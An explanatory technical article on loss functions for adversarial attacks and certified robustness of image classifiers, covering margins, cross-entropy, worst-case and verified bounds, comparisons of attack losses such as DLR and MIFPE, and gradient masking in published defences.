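# Loss functions for adversarial examples and certified robustness

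## Adversarial examples, margins and worst-case loss

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph, the change is too faint to see, and the classifier is a neural network that labelled the original correctly. A loss function measures how bad the classifier's output is on a labelled input. An attacker changes the input to increase the loss, and a trainer changes the network to reduce it. Proving that no adversarial example exists near a given input requires an upper bound on the loss, or on the scores used to compute it, that holds for every allowed change.

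Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradient descent to get PDF malware past detectors in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and coined the term "adversarial examples". Madry and colleagues then gave the defender's task its usual min-max form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The defender looks for the network parameters that minimise the average of the highest loss an adversary can reach within the allowed changes to each input.

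### Logits, margins and perturbation balls

A classifier with K classes computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest. Write z_k for the logit of class k and y for the true class. The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest of the others:

m = z_y − max z_k, over all k other than y

The classifier is right exactly when the margin m is positive. A tie (m = 0) counts as an error here.

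Papers differ in the sign of the margin, so it helps to check the sign when moving between them. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) subtracts the true class's logit from the others and certifies an input when an upper bound on the result is negative. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) subtracts in the same order and calls the result the "negative margin", so a positive value is a misclassification. A paper that certifies an input when a lower bound is positive uses the convention adopted here.

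The attacker may change an input by at most a distance epsilon in some norm, and the perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within that distance of the original. In the l-infinity norm, each coordinate may change independently by up to epsilon, so the ball is a cube with sides of 2 × epsilon. In the l2 norm, epsilon limits the straight-line length of the whole change, so the ball is round. Researchers usually scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and quote l-infinity limits in steps of the 8-bit colour scale, such as 8/255.

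The same epsilon allows changes of very different sizes in the l2 and l-infinity norms. Moving each of the 3,072 coordinates of a 32 × 32 colour image by 8/255 gives a change whose l-infinity size is 8/255 but whose l2 length is 1.74, about 55 times as large. A robustness figure therefore cannot be interpreted without its norm and epsilon. Neither norm's ball captures what people can or cannot see, and *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) calls the l-infinity limit a commonly used proxy for imperceptibility.

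The running example is a network small enough to solve by hand. It takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and has two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). ReLU leaves positive values alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The logits are A = h1 − 0.4 and B = h2. The input is (1, 1), the true class is A, and the perturbation ball is l-infinity with epsilon 0.5, so x1 and x2 may each lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. At (1, 1), h1 is 2 and h2 is 0, so the logits are A = 1.6 and B = 0, and the clean margin is 1.6.

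### Cross-entropy in place of the error count

The goal is a positive margin, but a yes-or-no measure of success makes a poor training objective. A small change to the example network's weights might move its margin at (1, 1) from 1.6 to 1.59. The error count and its gradient both stay at zero, which gives an optimiser no information about which direction is better. The count jumps where the margin crosses zero. Robey and colleagues point out that the classification error is a discontinuous function of the parameters, which rules out gradient methods.

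Trainers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error count. The usual choice is cross-entropy. It converts the logits into probabilities by the softmax rule, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), and takes minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. Dividing through by exp(z_y) gives a more useful form:

L = −ln p_y = ln(1 + Σ exp(−(z_y − z_k))), summing over all k other than y

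L depends only on logit differences, so adding the same number to every logit leaves it unchanged. L also falls whenever any of these differences grows. Both properties matter for the certified bounds below. For the example network, the sum has a single term, and the clean loss is ln(1 + exp(−1.6)) = 0.184.

The standard argument for minimizing a surrogate loss is that it is an upper bound on the error count, so reducing it also reduces the errors. Cross-entropy in natural logarithms needs a small correction, because a misclassified example can have a loss as low as ln 2, or 0.693, rather than 1. The error rate is therefore at most the average loss divided by ln 2, so an average loss of 0.2 guarantees an error rate of no more than 29%.

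### Reading the sign of the margin from the loss

That figure of ln 2 comes from a short calculation. Every term in the sum for L is positive, and the largest is exp(−m), which belongs to the strongest rival class. There are K − 1 terms, so the whole sum lies between exp(−m) and (K − 1) × exp(−m). Hence

ln(1 + exp(−m)) ≤ L ≤ ln(1 + (K − 1) × exp(−m))

Suppose the classifier is wrong, so that m is zero or negative. Then exp(−m) is at least 1, and the left-hand inequality makes L at least ln 2. Suppose instead that it is right. Then exp(−m) is below 1, and the right-hand inequality puts L below ln K. Turning both statements round gives the rule:

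- If L is below ln 2, the input is correctly classified.
- If L is ln K or more, it is misclassified.
- Anywhere from ln 2 up to ln K, the loss alone does not settle the matter.

A loss below ln 2 means that the true class has more than half the probability, so no other class can match it. With K classes, a loss of ln K or more means that the true class has a probability of at most 1/K, so some other class must have at least as much. For ten classes, the two thresholds are 0.693 and 2.303.

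The thresholds ln 2 and ln K cannot be tightened. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) show in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that the loss on a correct output can come arbitrarily close to ln K when the true class is barely ahead in a near-tie of all K classes, and that the loss on an error can come arbitrarily close to ln 2 when a single rival ties with the true class and the remaining classes are far behind. With two classes the thresholds coincide, so the loss always gives the sign of the margin. With a thousand classes, a loss between 0.693 and 6.908 does not determine the sign.

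Inside the band, a wrong answer can have a much lower loss than a right one. Robey and colleagues give a construction that shows this, illustrated here with ten classes. If the true class has probability 0.11, one rival has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each, the classifier is right and the loss is 2.207. If the true class has 0.49 and a single rival has 0.51, the classifier is wrong but the loss is only 0.713. An attacker choosing the point with the higher cross-entropy would keep the first and discard the second, which is the adversarial example.

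So whenever the logits are available, one should use the margin to judge whether an input is classified correctly. The thresholds are for when only the loss value is available, as in a training log.

### The worst case over the ball

Robustness depends on every point in the perturbation ball around an input, and two quantities describe it. The worst-case margin is the smallest margin in the ball, and the worst-case loss is the largest loss. If the worst-case margin is positive, the classifier labels every point in the ball correctly, so the ball contains no adversarial examples.

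For the example network a little case-work is enough. Throughout the ball x1 + x2 is at least 1, so the first ReLU never cuts anything off. The second one does, depending on which coordinate is larger. Where x1 is at least x2, the margin is (x1 + x2 − 0.4) − (x1 − x2), which simplifies to 2 × x2 − 0.4. Where x1 is smaller, h2 is zero and the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.4. Neither expression can go below 0.6 in the ball, and both equal 0.6 at the corner (0.5, 0.5). The worst-case margin is therefore 0.6, and the worst-case loss is ln(1 + exp(−0.6)) = 0.437. The network is robust at this input. (The corner is not the only worst point: the margin is 0.6 all along the edge where x2 = 0.5. An l2 ball of radius 0.5 touches that edge at (1, 0.5), so for this particular network it has the same worst case.)

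The hand calculation worked because one ReLU split the ball into two pieces, with a linear formula on each. Each additional ReLU that can switch on or off within the ball may double the number of pieces. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) determine robustness from the sign of this minimum and note that computing it is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every network.

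Even when the worst-case loss is computed exactly, a network with a lower average can be less robust. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, one network has a worst-case margin of 0.1 on every test input. It is robust on all of them, and its average worst-case loss is 0.644. Another network has a worst-case margin of 5 on 70% of the inputs and −0.1 on the remaining 30%. It fails on that 30%, yet its average worst-case loss is 0.228.

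Le and colleagues ask which losses rank classifiers in the same order as the robust error rate on every dataset and at every radius. They prove that the only such losses are the error count itself, rescaled by a positive factor, plus an offset that may depend on the label. For cross-entropy and the margin, among others, they construct pairs in which a classifier with no robust errors has a higher worst-case loss than one that fails on almost every example. Their adversary is more general than the one described here, but the theorems include the ordinary case of a separate limit on each input. The theorems don't show that such pairs are common. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained image networks in which the network with the lower worst-case loss had the higher robust error rate, based on estimates of the worst case obtained from attacks.

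### Bounds from below and from above

Since the exact worst case is usually out of reach, people work with numbers on either side of it. An attack searches the ball by following gradients and returns one point. The loss there, the adversarial loss, cannot exceed the worst-case loss, because the attack's point is only one of the candidates. A verifier works from the opposite side and proves a lower bound on each logit difference z_y − z_k that holds over the entire ball. Putting those bounds into the cross-entropy formula in place of the true differences gives the verified loss. Together:

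adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss

The right-hand inequality holds because cross-entropy, as noted earlier, depends only on logit differences and rises when any of them shrinks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) states these two properties as the conditions that any loss must meet. At every point of the ball, each true difference is at least as large as its proved bound, so the true loss is at most the verified loss. With three or more classes, a gap can remain even if every bound is exact, because the verified loss combines the smallest differences for all rival classes, and these may occur at different points.

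In the running example, an attack that stopped too early at (0.5, 1) would report a margin of 1.1 and an adversarial loss of 0.287. A verifier that could prove only that the margin never drops below 0.2 would give a verified loss of 0.598. The true worst case, 0.437, lies between them. Combining the inequalities with the thresholds gives these conclusions:

| Loss | Below ln 2 | From ln 2 up to ln K | ln K or more |
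|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss | The attack's point is correct; the rest of the ball is open | Check the logits at that point | The attack has found an adversarial example |
| Worst-case loss | Robust | Undecided | Not robust |
| Verified loss | Proved robust | Check the sign of each bound | No proof, and no evidence of an error either |

Raghunathan and colleagues point out that minimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss can steer the optimiser towards parameter values where the bound is loose, because the objective looks better there than it should. A loose upper bound makes the objective look worse than it should, so the optimiser tends to avoid those values.

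Accuracies over a test set obey a similar chain. True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly throughout their balls. Certified accuracy is the share for which someone has proved this, and attacked accuracy is the share that survive a particular attack. An input with a proof cannot fall to any attack, and an input that has fallen is certainly not robust, so

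certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy

A better verifier can raise certified accuracy, and a better attack can lower measured accuracy under attack, without any change to the network. Both figures should therefore be reported with the method and computing time used to obtain them. When a certificate shows only that the predicted class does not change, certified accuracy also requires a separate check that the prediction is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such a certificate on a misclassified input guarantees only that the classifier stays wrong nearby.

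How tightly certified and attacked accuracy bound a network's true robust accuracy depends heavily on the training method. Mao and colleagues report both figures for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. One network, trained purely on a verified loss for an l-infinity epsilon of 8/255, had a certified accuracy of 35.28% and an attacked accuracy of 35.48%, so its true robust accuracy on those test images is known to within 0.2 points. Another, trained on a mixture of adversarial and verified loss for the smaller epsilon of 2/255, had 64.41% and 67.69%. A third, also at 2/255 but trained only against attacks, had the highest attacked accuracy of the three, 72.41%, and a certified accuracy of about zero. The zero is extrapolated from the first ten images, none of which the verifier could settle within 1,000 seconds each. The attack-trained network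 may well be more robust than the one trained on the mixture, but these figures cannot establish that, because its true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between zero and 72.41%.

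## Choosing the loss an attack maximises

The choice of loss is a common reason an attack misses an adversarial example in the ball, because the gradient of the loss determines where the attack moves. Attacks using other losses often find adversarial examples that are missed with cross-entropy, the obvious choice because training already uses it. On a few networks, switching from cross-entropy lowers the measured robust accuracy by tens of percentage points.

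### The gradient step and the projection

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step. It moves every coordinate by epsilon, up or down, whichever raises the attack loss L:

x' = x + ε × sign(∇L(x))

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Madry and colleagues used, takes many smaller steps of size α and returns to the perturbation ball after each one:

x ← P(x + α × sign(∇L(x)))

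P is the projection, which replaces a point outside the ball with the nearest point inside it. For an l-infinity ball, this means clipping each coordinate to within epsilon of its original value (and to the valid pixel range). For an l2 ball, the attack steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the total change to length epsilon whenever it is longer. PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball, and attackers often repeat it from several such points.

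In the running example, the margin at (1, 1) has gradient (1, 1) if we take the slope of a ReLU at zero to be zero, as software usually does. FGSM therefore lowers both coordinates by 0.5 and reaches (0.5, 0.5), where the margin has its worst-case value of 0.6. PGD with steps of 0.2 moves to (0.8, 0.8), then (0.6, 0.6), then (0.4, 0.4), which is outside the allowed region, so the projection returns it to (0.5, 0.5).

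That network has only two classes, so its cross-entropy rises exactly when its margin falls. In exact arithmetic, PGD would take the same path with either loss. With three or more classes, the two losses weight the incorrect classes differently, so PGD can take different paths.

### The losses and their gradients

By the chain rule, the gradient of a loss with respect to the input is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. The weights are the derivatives of the loss with respect to each logit, and attack losses differ only in these weights.

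**Cross-entropy**, −ln p_y, has weight p_y − 1 on the true class and p_k on each rival k. The attack pushes the true logit down and each rival logit up in proportion to that rival's probability.

**Targeted cross-entropy**, ln p_t, steers the input towards a chosen wrong class t. Its weight is 1 − p_t on the target and −p_k on every other class.

**The margin loss** is the margin with its sign reversed, max z_k − z_y over all k other than y. It has weight 1 on the leading rival, −1 on the true class and 0 elsewhere. It goes back to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), which minimises a targeted form, max(max z_k − z_t, −κ), where t is the target class and the inner maximum is over all k other than t. The constant κ sets how far ahead the target must be before the attack stops increasing the lead.

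**The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR)** comes from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Write z_(1), z_(2), z_(3) and so on for the logits in descending order. Then

DLR = −(z_y − max z_k) / (z_(1) − z_(3)), with the maximum over all k other than y

The value lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and is positive when it is wrong. Multiplying all logits by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, does not change it. While the classifier is right, let a and b be the true class's leads over the second- and third-largest logits. The weights are then −(b − a)/b² on the true class, 1/b on the second and −a/b² on the third. So the attack pushes the third class down, which no loss based only on the top two logits does.

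Targeted DLR needs a different denominator. If the target happened to rank third, numerator and denominator would be equal and the loss would stay at −1 wherever the input moved. Croce and Hein therefore use

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

With logits (5, 3, 1, −1), the first class true and the third as target, the targeted DLR loss is −4/5 and has a usable gradient. Let D be the denominator and d = z_y − z_t. The gradient is 1/D for the target logit and −1/D + d/D² for the true logit while it is the largest. The third- and fourth-largest logits each get −d/(2D²), added to any gradient they already have. DLR needs at least three classes, and its targeted form needs at least four.

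Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) proposed the **probability margin loss**, p_max − p_y, in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. Here p_max is the largest probability among the wrong classes. The loss's gradient is p_y times the gradient of cross-entropy plus p_max times the gradient of targeted cross-entropy, with the most probable wrong class as the target. Xie and colleagues also point out that adding the two cross-entropies without these weights gives exactly the ordinary margin loss, because −ln p_y + ln p_max = z_max − z_y.

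**MIFPE** (short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors") is cross-entropy on logits divided by the current gap between the top two, z_(1) − z_(2). Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) restate it in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*; two of them had proposed it in 2023. The attack must treat the gap as a constant when it differentiates. The top two rescaled logits always differ by 1, so differentiating through the gap would leave the loss with no gradient when there are only two classes. If q_k are the probabilities after rescaling, the weights are those of cross-entropy with q in place of p, divided by the gap.

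The table gives each loss for a three-class classifier with logits (5, 3, 1), where the first class is the true one. The last column is for the same classifier with all its logits multiplied by 100.

| Attack loss | Value | Weights on the three logits | After multiplying by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.143 | −0.133, 0.117, 0.016 | Zero in single precision |
| Targeted cross-entropy, second class | −2.143 | −0.867, 0.883, −0.016 | −1, 1, 0 |
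| Margin | −2 | −1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.125, 0.250, −0.125 | Same value and direction |
| Probability margin | −0.750 | −0.217, 0.205, 0.012 | Zero in single precision |
| MIFPE | 0.408 | −0.167, 0.122, 0.045 | Same value and direction |

### A perfect search with the wrong loss

A better optimiser may not help an attack that maximises cross-entropy, because cross-entropy can be higher at a correctly classified point than at a misclassified one. Suppose a problem has three classes, so the true class has a logit lead over each of two rivals. At point P the leads are (0.1, 0.1), so the classifier is right, and the cross-entropy is ln(1 + 2 × exp(−0.1)) = 1.033. At point Q they are (−0.1, 5), so the classifier is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only ln(1 + exp(0.1) + exp(−5)) = 0.748.

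The margin loss ranks P and Q correctly, giving −0.1 for P and 0.1 for Q. DLR also ranks them correctly, with values of −1 and 0.020, as does the probability margin, with −0.034 and 0.050.

A real attack may never reach Q on its way through the ball. Suppose P is the original input and only one pixel may change, which is already at the bottom of its range and so can only increase. Suppose also that the logits change linearly as the pixel increases, with Q at the far end of the range. Cross-entropy is then convex along the line from P to Q, so its maximum is at one of the two ends, in this case P. The gradient at P also points away from Q, because raising the pixel at first lowers the loss. A perfect maximiser of cross-entropy would therefore return the original image, even though the classifier is wrong over the whole far half of the range. The margin loss and DLR both rise from the first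 step towards Q.

A random start in that far half would reveal the error, provided the attack checks the prediction at every point it visits and doesn't only compare losses. This check takes almost no extra computation, and an attack should always include it.

MIFPE also ranks P and Q correctly (0.551 and 1.313), but a correct ranking is guaranteed only for up to eight classes. After rescaling, the loss is at most ln(1 + (K − 1)/e) for a correct output and at least ln(1 + e) for an error. These ranges overlap from nine classes on, so on CIFAR-10 even MIFPE can in principle give a correctly classified point a higher loss than an adversarial one.

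### When the logits are large

Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but can still defeat an attack that maximises cross-entropy. For logits (5, 3, 1), the cross-entropy gradient gives the second class a weight of 0.117. For (500, 300, 100), that weight is about exp(−200), or 10⁻⁸⁷. Single precision cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the weight to zero. Every weight in the gradient is then zero, and the attack cannot change the input. The multiplication doesn't change DLR, which is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 before it and −200/400 = −0.5 after it.

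In exact arithmetic, the sign step would prevent this because it ignores the size of the gradient. In floating point, however, a small enough gradient is stored as zero, and the sign of zero is zero, as Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* for the same method aimed at a target class. Rounding also distorts the attack well before the gradient vanishes. Once the true class's logit leads by about 17, single precision rounds p_y to exactly 1, so the weight p_y − 1 becomes zero while the rivals' small weights remain nonzero. The attack then pushes the rivals up without pushing the true class down.

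Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network from another group. They ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy with an l-infinity epsilon of 0.031, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Without any division, the gradient was zero in nearly every coordinate and the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much more accurate figure. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the same network had an attacked accuracy of 79.12% with cross-entropy and 40.07% with the margin loss. An earlier case is in Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, a short paper on a defence that made the inputs to the softmax larger. Shrinking those inputs, with two other minor changes to a standard attack, let them reach the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of MNIST images. (MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in ten classes.)

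The probability margin has the same weakness as cross-entropy because it depends on the same probabilities. When the logits are multiplied by 100, its value rounds to −1 in floating point and its gradient is zero. The margin loss is not scale-invariant either, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle defeat it. But multiplying the logits by 100 only multiplies its gradient by 100, which leaves the sign step unchanged.

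When the classifier is sure of the true class, targeted cross-entropy gives weights close to −1 on the true class and 1 on the target, so the attack begins at full strength. Ozbulak and colleagues prove that the gradient fades only once the classifier is sure of the target. By then the input is already an adversarial example, so the fading doesn't affect the measurement of robustness.

The size of the wrong class's lead matters to an attacker who wants a confident error, or one that carries over to other networks. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) attacked one network trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) to try to fool another. With targeted cross-entropy, the target's lead over the other classes grew for a few steps and then stopped. The paper's remedies include dividing the logits by a constant, or dividing them by the gap between the top two, as MIFPE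 does.

### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner made the first systematic comparison of attack losses, using undefended networks. They looked for the smallest change that reaches a target class t, rather than searching within a fixed ball. To find it, they minimised the size of the change plus a constant c times an objective f that falls as the input approaches the target. They tried seven objectives on 1,000 random MNIST instances, searching for the best c in 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each. The table shows the mean l2 size of the change and the success rate for a random target and for the hardest of the nine possible targets, using the variant that keeps pixels in range through a change of variables.

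| Objective to minimise | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|
| f1, cross-entropy | 4.35, 100% | 7.76, 100% |
| f2, gap between probabilities, cut off at zero | 3.22, 44% | 2.93, 18% |
| f3, smoothed gap between probabilities | 3.47, 44% | 3.09, 17% |
| f4, shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 4.03, 55% | 3.55, 24% |
| f5, minus the logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58, 100% | 6.42, 100% |
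| f6, gap between logits, cut off at zero | 3.47, 100% | 6.03, 100% |
| f7, smoothed gap between logits | 3.53, 100% | 6.20, 100% |

The means cover only successful attacks. The mean of 2.93 for f2 comes from the 18% of cases in which it worked, so it can't be compared with the mean of 6.03 for f6. Carlini and Wagner built their attacks on f6, the margin loss.

They attribute the difference to the constant c. On a confident network, the gradient they measured for f1 averaged 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the adversarial example, and the search moves towards the target without keeping the change small. For f4, the average constant was a million. The gap between logits changes at a fairly even rate during the search, so one constant works throughout.

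In Carlini and Wagner's table, cross-entropy (f1) always succeeds, with changes 25% to 29% larger than those of f6, while f2, f3 and f4 often fail. They nevertheless call cross-entropy the worst performer. The printed formulas make this verdict harder to interpret, because the one for f1 has the wrong sign for reaching a target and the one for f5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. The obvious correction, −ln(2p_t), makes f5 targeted cross-entropy shifted by a constant, and f5 came close to the best. The tiny starting gradient reported for f1 would fit untargeted cross-entropy. The experiment is good evidence for using gaps between logits rather than gaps between probabilities on ordinary networks, but weak evidence against cross-entropy. The argument about c also does not apply to PGD, which has a fixed ball and no such constant.

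Ozbulak and colleagues also attacked ordinary networks, trained on ImageNet, and held the total perturbation equal across attacks. Attacks that took the sign of the cross-entropy gradient at each step needed more iterations than those that used the gradient itself or the margin loss. Taking the sign discards the information about which pixels matter most.

### Comparisons on adversarially trained networks

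Croce and Hein compared cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on 43 networks from published defences against l-infinity attacks. Each attack had 100 steps and five restarts. They ran ordinary PGD at three step sizes, with and without momentum. They also ran their own version, Auto-PGD, which halves the step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. The table shows accuracy under attack, averaged over the networks. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

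| Method | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step size ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average accuracy under attack by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while changing the optimiser lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9. A few extreme networks account for much of the effect of the loss. On one of them, a single run of Auto-PGD left accuracy at 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.49% with DLR, a gap large enough to move the average over 43 networks by two points. Croce and Hein found that, on individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points weaker than DLR and never more than 5 points stronger. The choice of loss made little difference on the networks trained for l2 robustness.

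Xie and colleagues tested 29 newer networks, all among the highest-ranked on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. They set epsilon to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (its 100-class version) and to 4/255 for ImageNet. With 100 steps of plain PGD, the probability margin gave a lower accuracy than cross-entropy, DLR or the margin loss on all 29 networks. Its advantage over the best of those three ranged from 0.03 to 1.56 points and averaged about 1.3 on the eleven ImageNet networks. Cross-entropy was the weakest of the four losses on all 18 CIFAR networks, but it beat DLR on eight of the eleven ImageNet networks. DLR uses only a few logits, which may weaken it more when there are a thousand classes.

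The probability margin is nearly the same function as f2, which reached a random target in only 44% of attempts on an ordinary MNIST network. The difference likely arises because adversarially trained networks tend to give much less extreme probabilities, so a loss based on probabilities keeps a usable gradient.

That comparison of four losses leaves out MIFPE, but Xie and colleagues report results for it elsewhere, using the same plain PGD. MIFPE beat the probability margin on 28 of the 29 networks, typically by about half a point. The exception is an ImageNet classifier that mixes two networks, where accuracy was 62.53% under MIFPE and 59.20% under the probability margin. Their strongest attack uses the probability margin in a two-stage search, starting with only one of the margin's two terms. It came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks, on every network.

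Yu and colleagues asked whether rounding error explains the failures of cross-entropy. They assume the rounding error has a fixed upper limit, so the relative error is smallest when the useful part of the gradient is largest. Before the attack succeeds, that part is proportional to c × (1 − p_y), where c is the factor by which the attack rescales the logits and p_y is computed after rescaling. This product is small when c is very small, and also when c is very large because p_y is then close to 1, so the best value of c lies in between.

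MIFPE sets c to 1 divided by the gap between the top two logits. The refined version, T-MIFPE, sets c to t*/gap and chooses t* at each step to maximise the product. The formula for t* contains probabilities that depend on t*, so it has to be solved numerically. For logits (5, 3, 1), t* is about 1.14, and the useful part of the gradient is only 1% larger than with MIFPE's fixed value of 1. This suggests that the refinement should make little difference, and it made little difference in the experiments.

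Those experiments cover 30 networks, each attacked with 100 steps of PGD with momentum and a shrinking step size, from a single random seed. These five rows show the range of attacked accuracies:

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 93.69% | 93.88% | 94.49% | 93.63% | 93.62% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 63.18% | 60.51% | 60.60% | 60.10% | 60.09% |
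| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.57% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 with very large logits | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 32.16% | 32.24% | 32.80% | 30.06% | 30.08% |

Cross-entropy was stronger than the margin loss on 12 of the 30 networks, including all five for MNIST, so the margin loss is not a safe replacement for it. MIFPE beat the margin loss on 29 of the 30. T-MIFPE never improved on MIFPE by as much as 0.2 points, and it was slightly weaker on both ImageNet networks.

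The results are stronger evidence that rescaling helps than that rounding error is the reason. Even in exact arithmetic, dividing the logits by a number changes the relative weights of the rival classes, and therefore the direction of the gradient. For the network with very large logits, rounding is clearly the problem. For the others, where cross-entropy works fairly well and MIFPE gains two or three points, the change in direction could explain some or all of the gain. Running plain cross-entropy in double precision would help separate the two effects.

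### Aiming at each wrong class in turn

A perturbed input is an adversarial example if any other class's logit exceeds the true class's. The worst-case margin is therefore the smallest of K − 1 minima, one for each other class, and an attack can search for each minimum separately. An untargeted attack instead selects a class using the logits at its current point, and the class with the second-highest logit there may not be the one whose logit can exceed the true class's.

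For example, let an input have one coordinate x, which starts at 0 and may move between −1 and 1. Let the true class lead rival A by 0.5 − 0.3x and rival B by 1 + 1.5x. A is closer at the start, so the margin loss moves x up to 1, where the true class still leads A by 0.2. DLR and the probability margin start in the same direction. At x = −1, B leads the true class by 0.5. Any of these losses would move x directly there if it targeted B. Cross-entropy also moves x there, without a target, because its gradient combines the effects of both rivals and the lead over B changes five times as fast as the lead over A. This is the reverse of the case of P and Q, and helps to explain why neither loss is better on every network.

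Croce and Hein compared the untargeted DLR loss, run with five restarts, with the targeted version, run once for each of the nine classes with the highest logits at the original input. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack reduced accuracy further for 35 of 36 networks. The difference was usually one to six percentage points, but for one network accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%. Part of the improvement may come from extra computation, since the targeted attack used nine runs instead of five. On MNIST, the untargeted attack was stronger for six of nine networks.

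Nine targets cover every possible error when there are ten classes, but not when there are a thousand. In that case, an attack that targets only the nine highest-scoring wrong classes depends on being able to change the prediction to one of them.

### Which loss to use

If there is time for only one untargeted run against an adversarially trained network, MIFPE has the best record in these comparisons, and it is insensitive to the scale of the logits. The probability margin is a good alternative for such networks, particularly with many classes, but a poor choice for a network whose predictions have very high confidence. The margin loss is the simplest one that still works when the logits are large, and its sign shows whether the attack succeeded. Targeted DLR suits an evaluation that has time for several runs per input and must handle logits of unknown scale.

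Cross-entropy remains useful for attacking classifiers that add random noise to their own computation. These classifiers may misclassify a point just across the boundary on one run and not on the next. Raising the cross-entropy keeps lowering the true class's probability after the point crosses the boundary, which makes the error more likely to recur. On all nine randomised classifiers that Croce and Hein tested, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy further with cross-entropy than with DLR, by 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points. Targeted cross-entropy is used to reach a particular wrong class, with rescaled logits if the error must be confident.

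An evaluation that can use more than one loss should count an input towards robust accuracy only if every attack fails on it. When Xie and colleagues added Auto-PGD with targeted DLR to their own strongest attack, accuracy fell by a further 0.05 to 0.52 points on each of ten CIFAR-10 networks. Even an attack with a good loss can miss many adversarial examples. On one of Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy was 47.05% under T-MIFPE but 39.76% under AutoAttack, which takes far more steps and includes one attack that uses no gradients.

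## Testing whether the loss made an attack fail

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. The ball may contain no adversarial example, or the attack may have missed one because the gradient gave no useful direction, the search stopped too early, or the loss was highest at points the classifier still labeled correctly.

Defenders have often mistaken a failed attack for robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all the original papers had tried adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues found stronger attacks on all thirteen using well-known techniques, and most of the defended networks were no more robust than a baseline without the defence.

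### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when the ball contains adversarial examples but the gradient of the attack loss is zero, unstable or otherwise useless for finding them. One form is the zero gradients caused by very large logits, and a network's architecture can produce others.

One of the thirteen defences masks gradients on purpose. It replaces the ReLU with k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which outputs are kept, so the loss consists of small plateaus with jumps between them, and the gradient describes only the current plateau. Its authors claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained version on CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity epsilon of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations of the input at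 each step. They still used cross-entropy, so a failed attack can sometimes be fixed without changing the loss.

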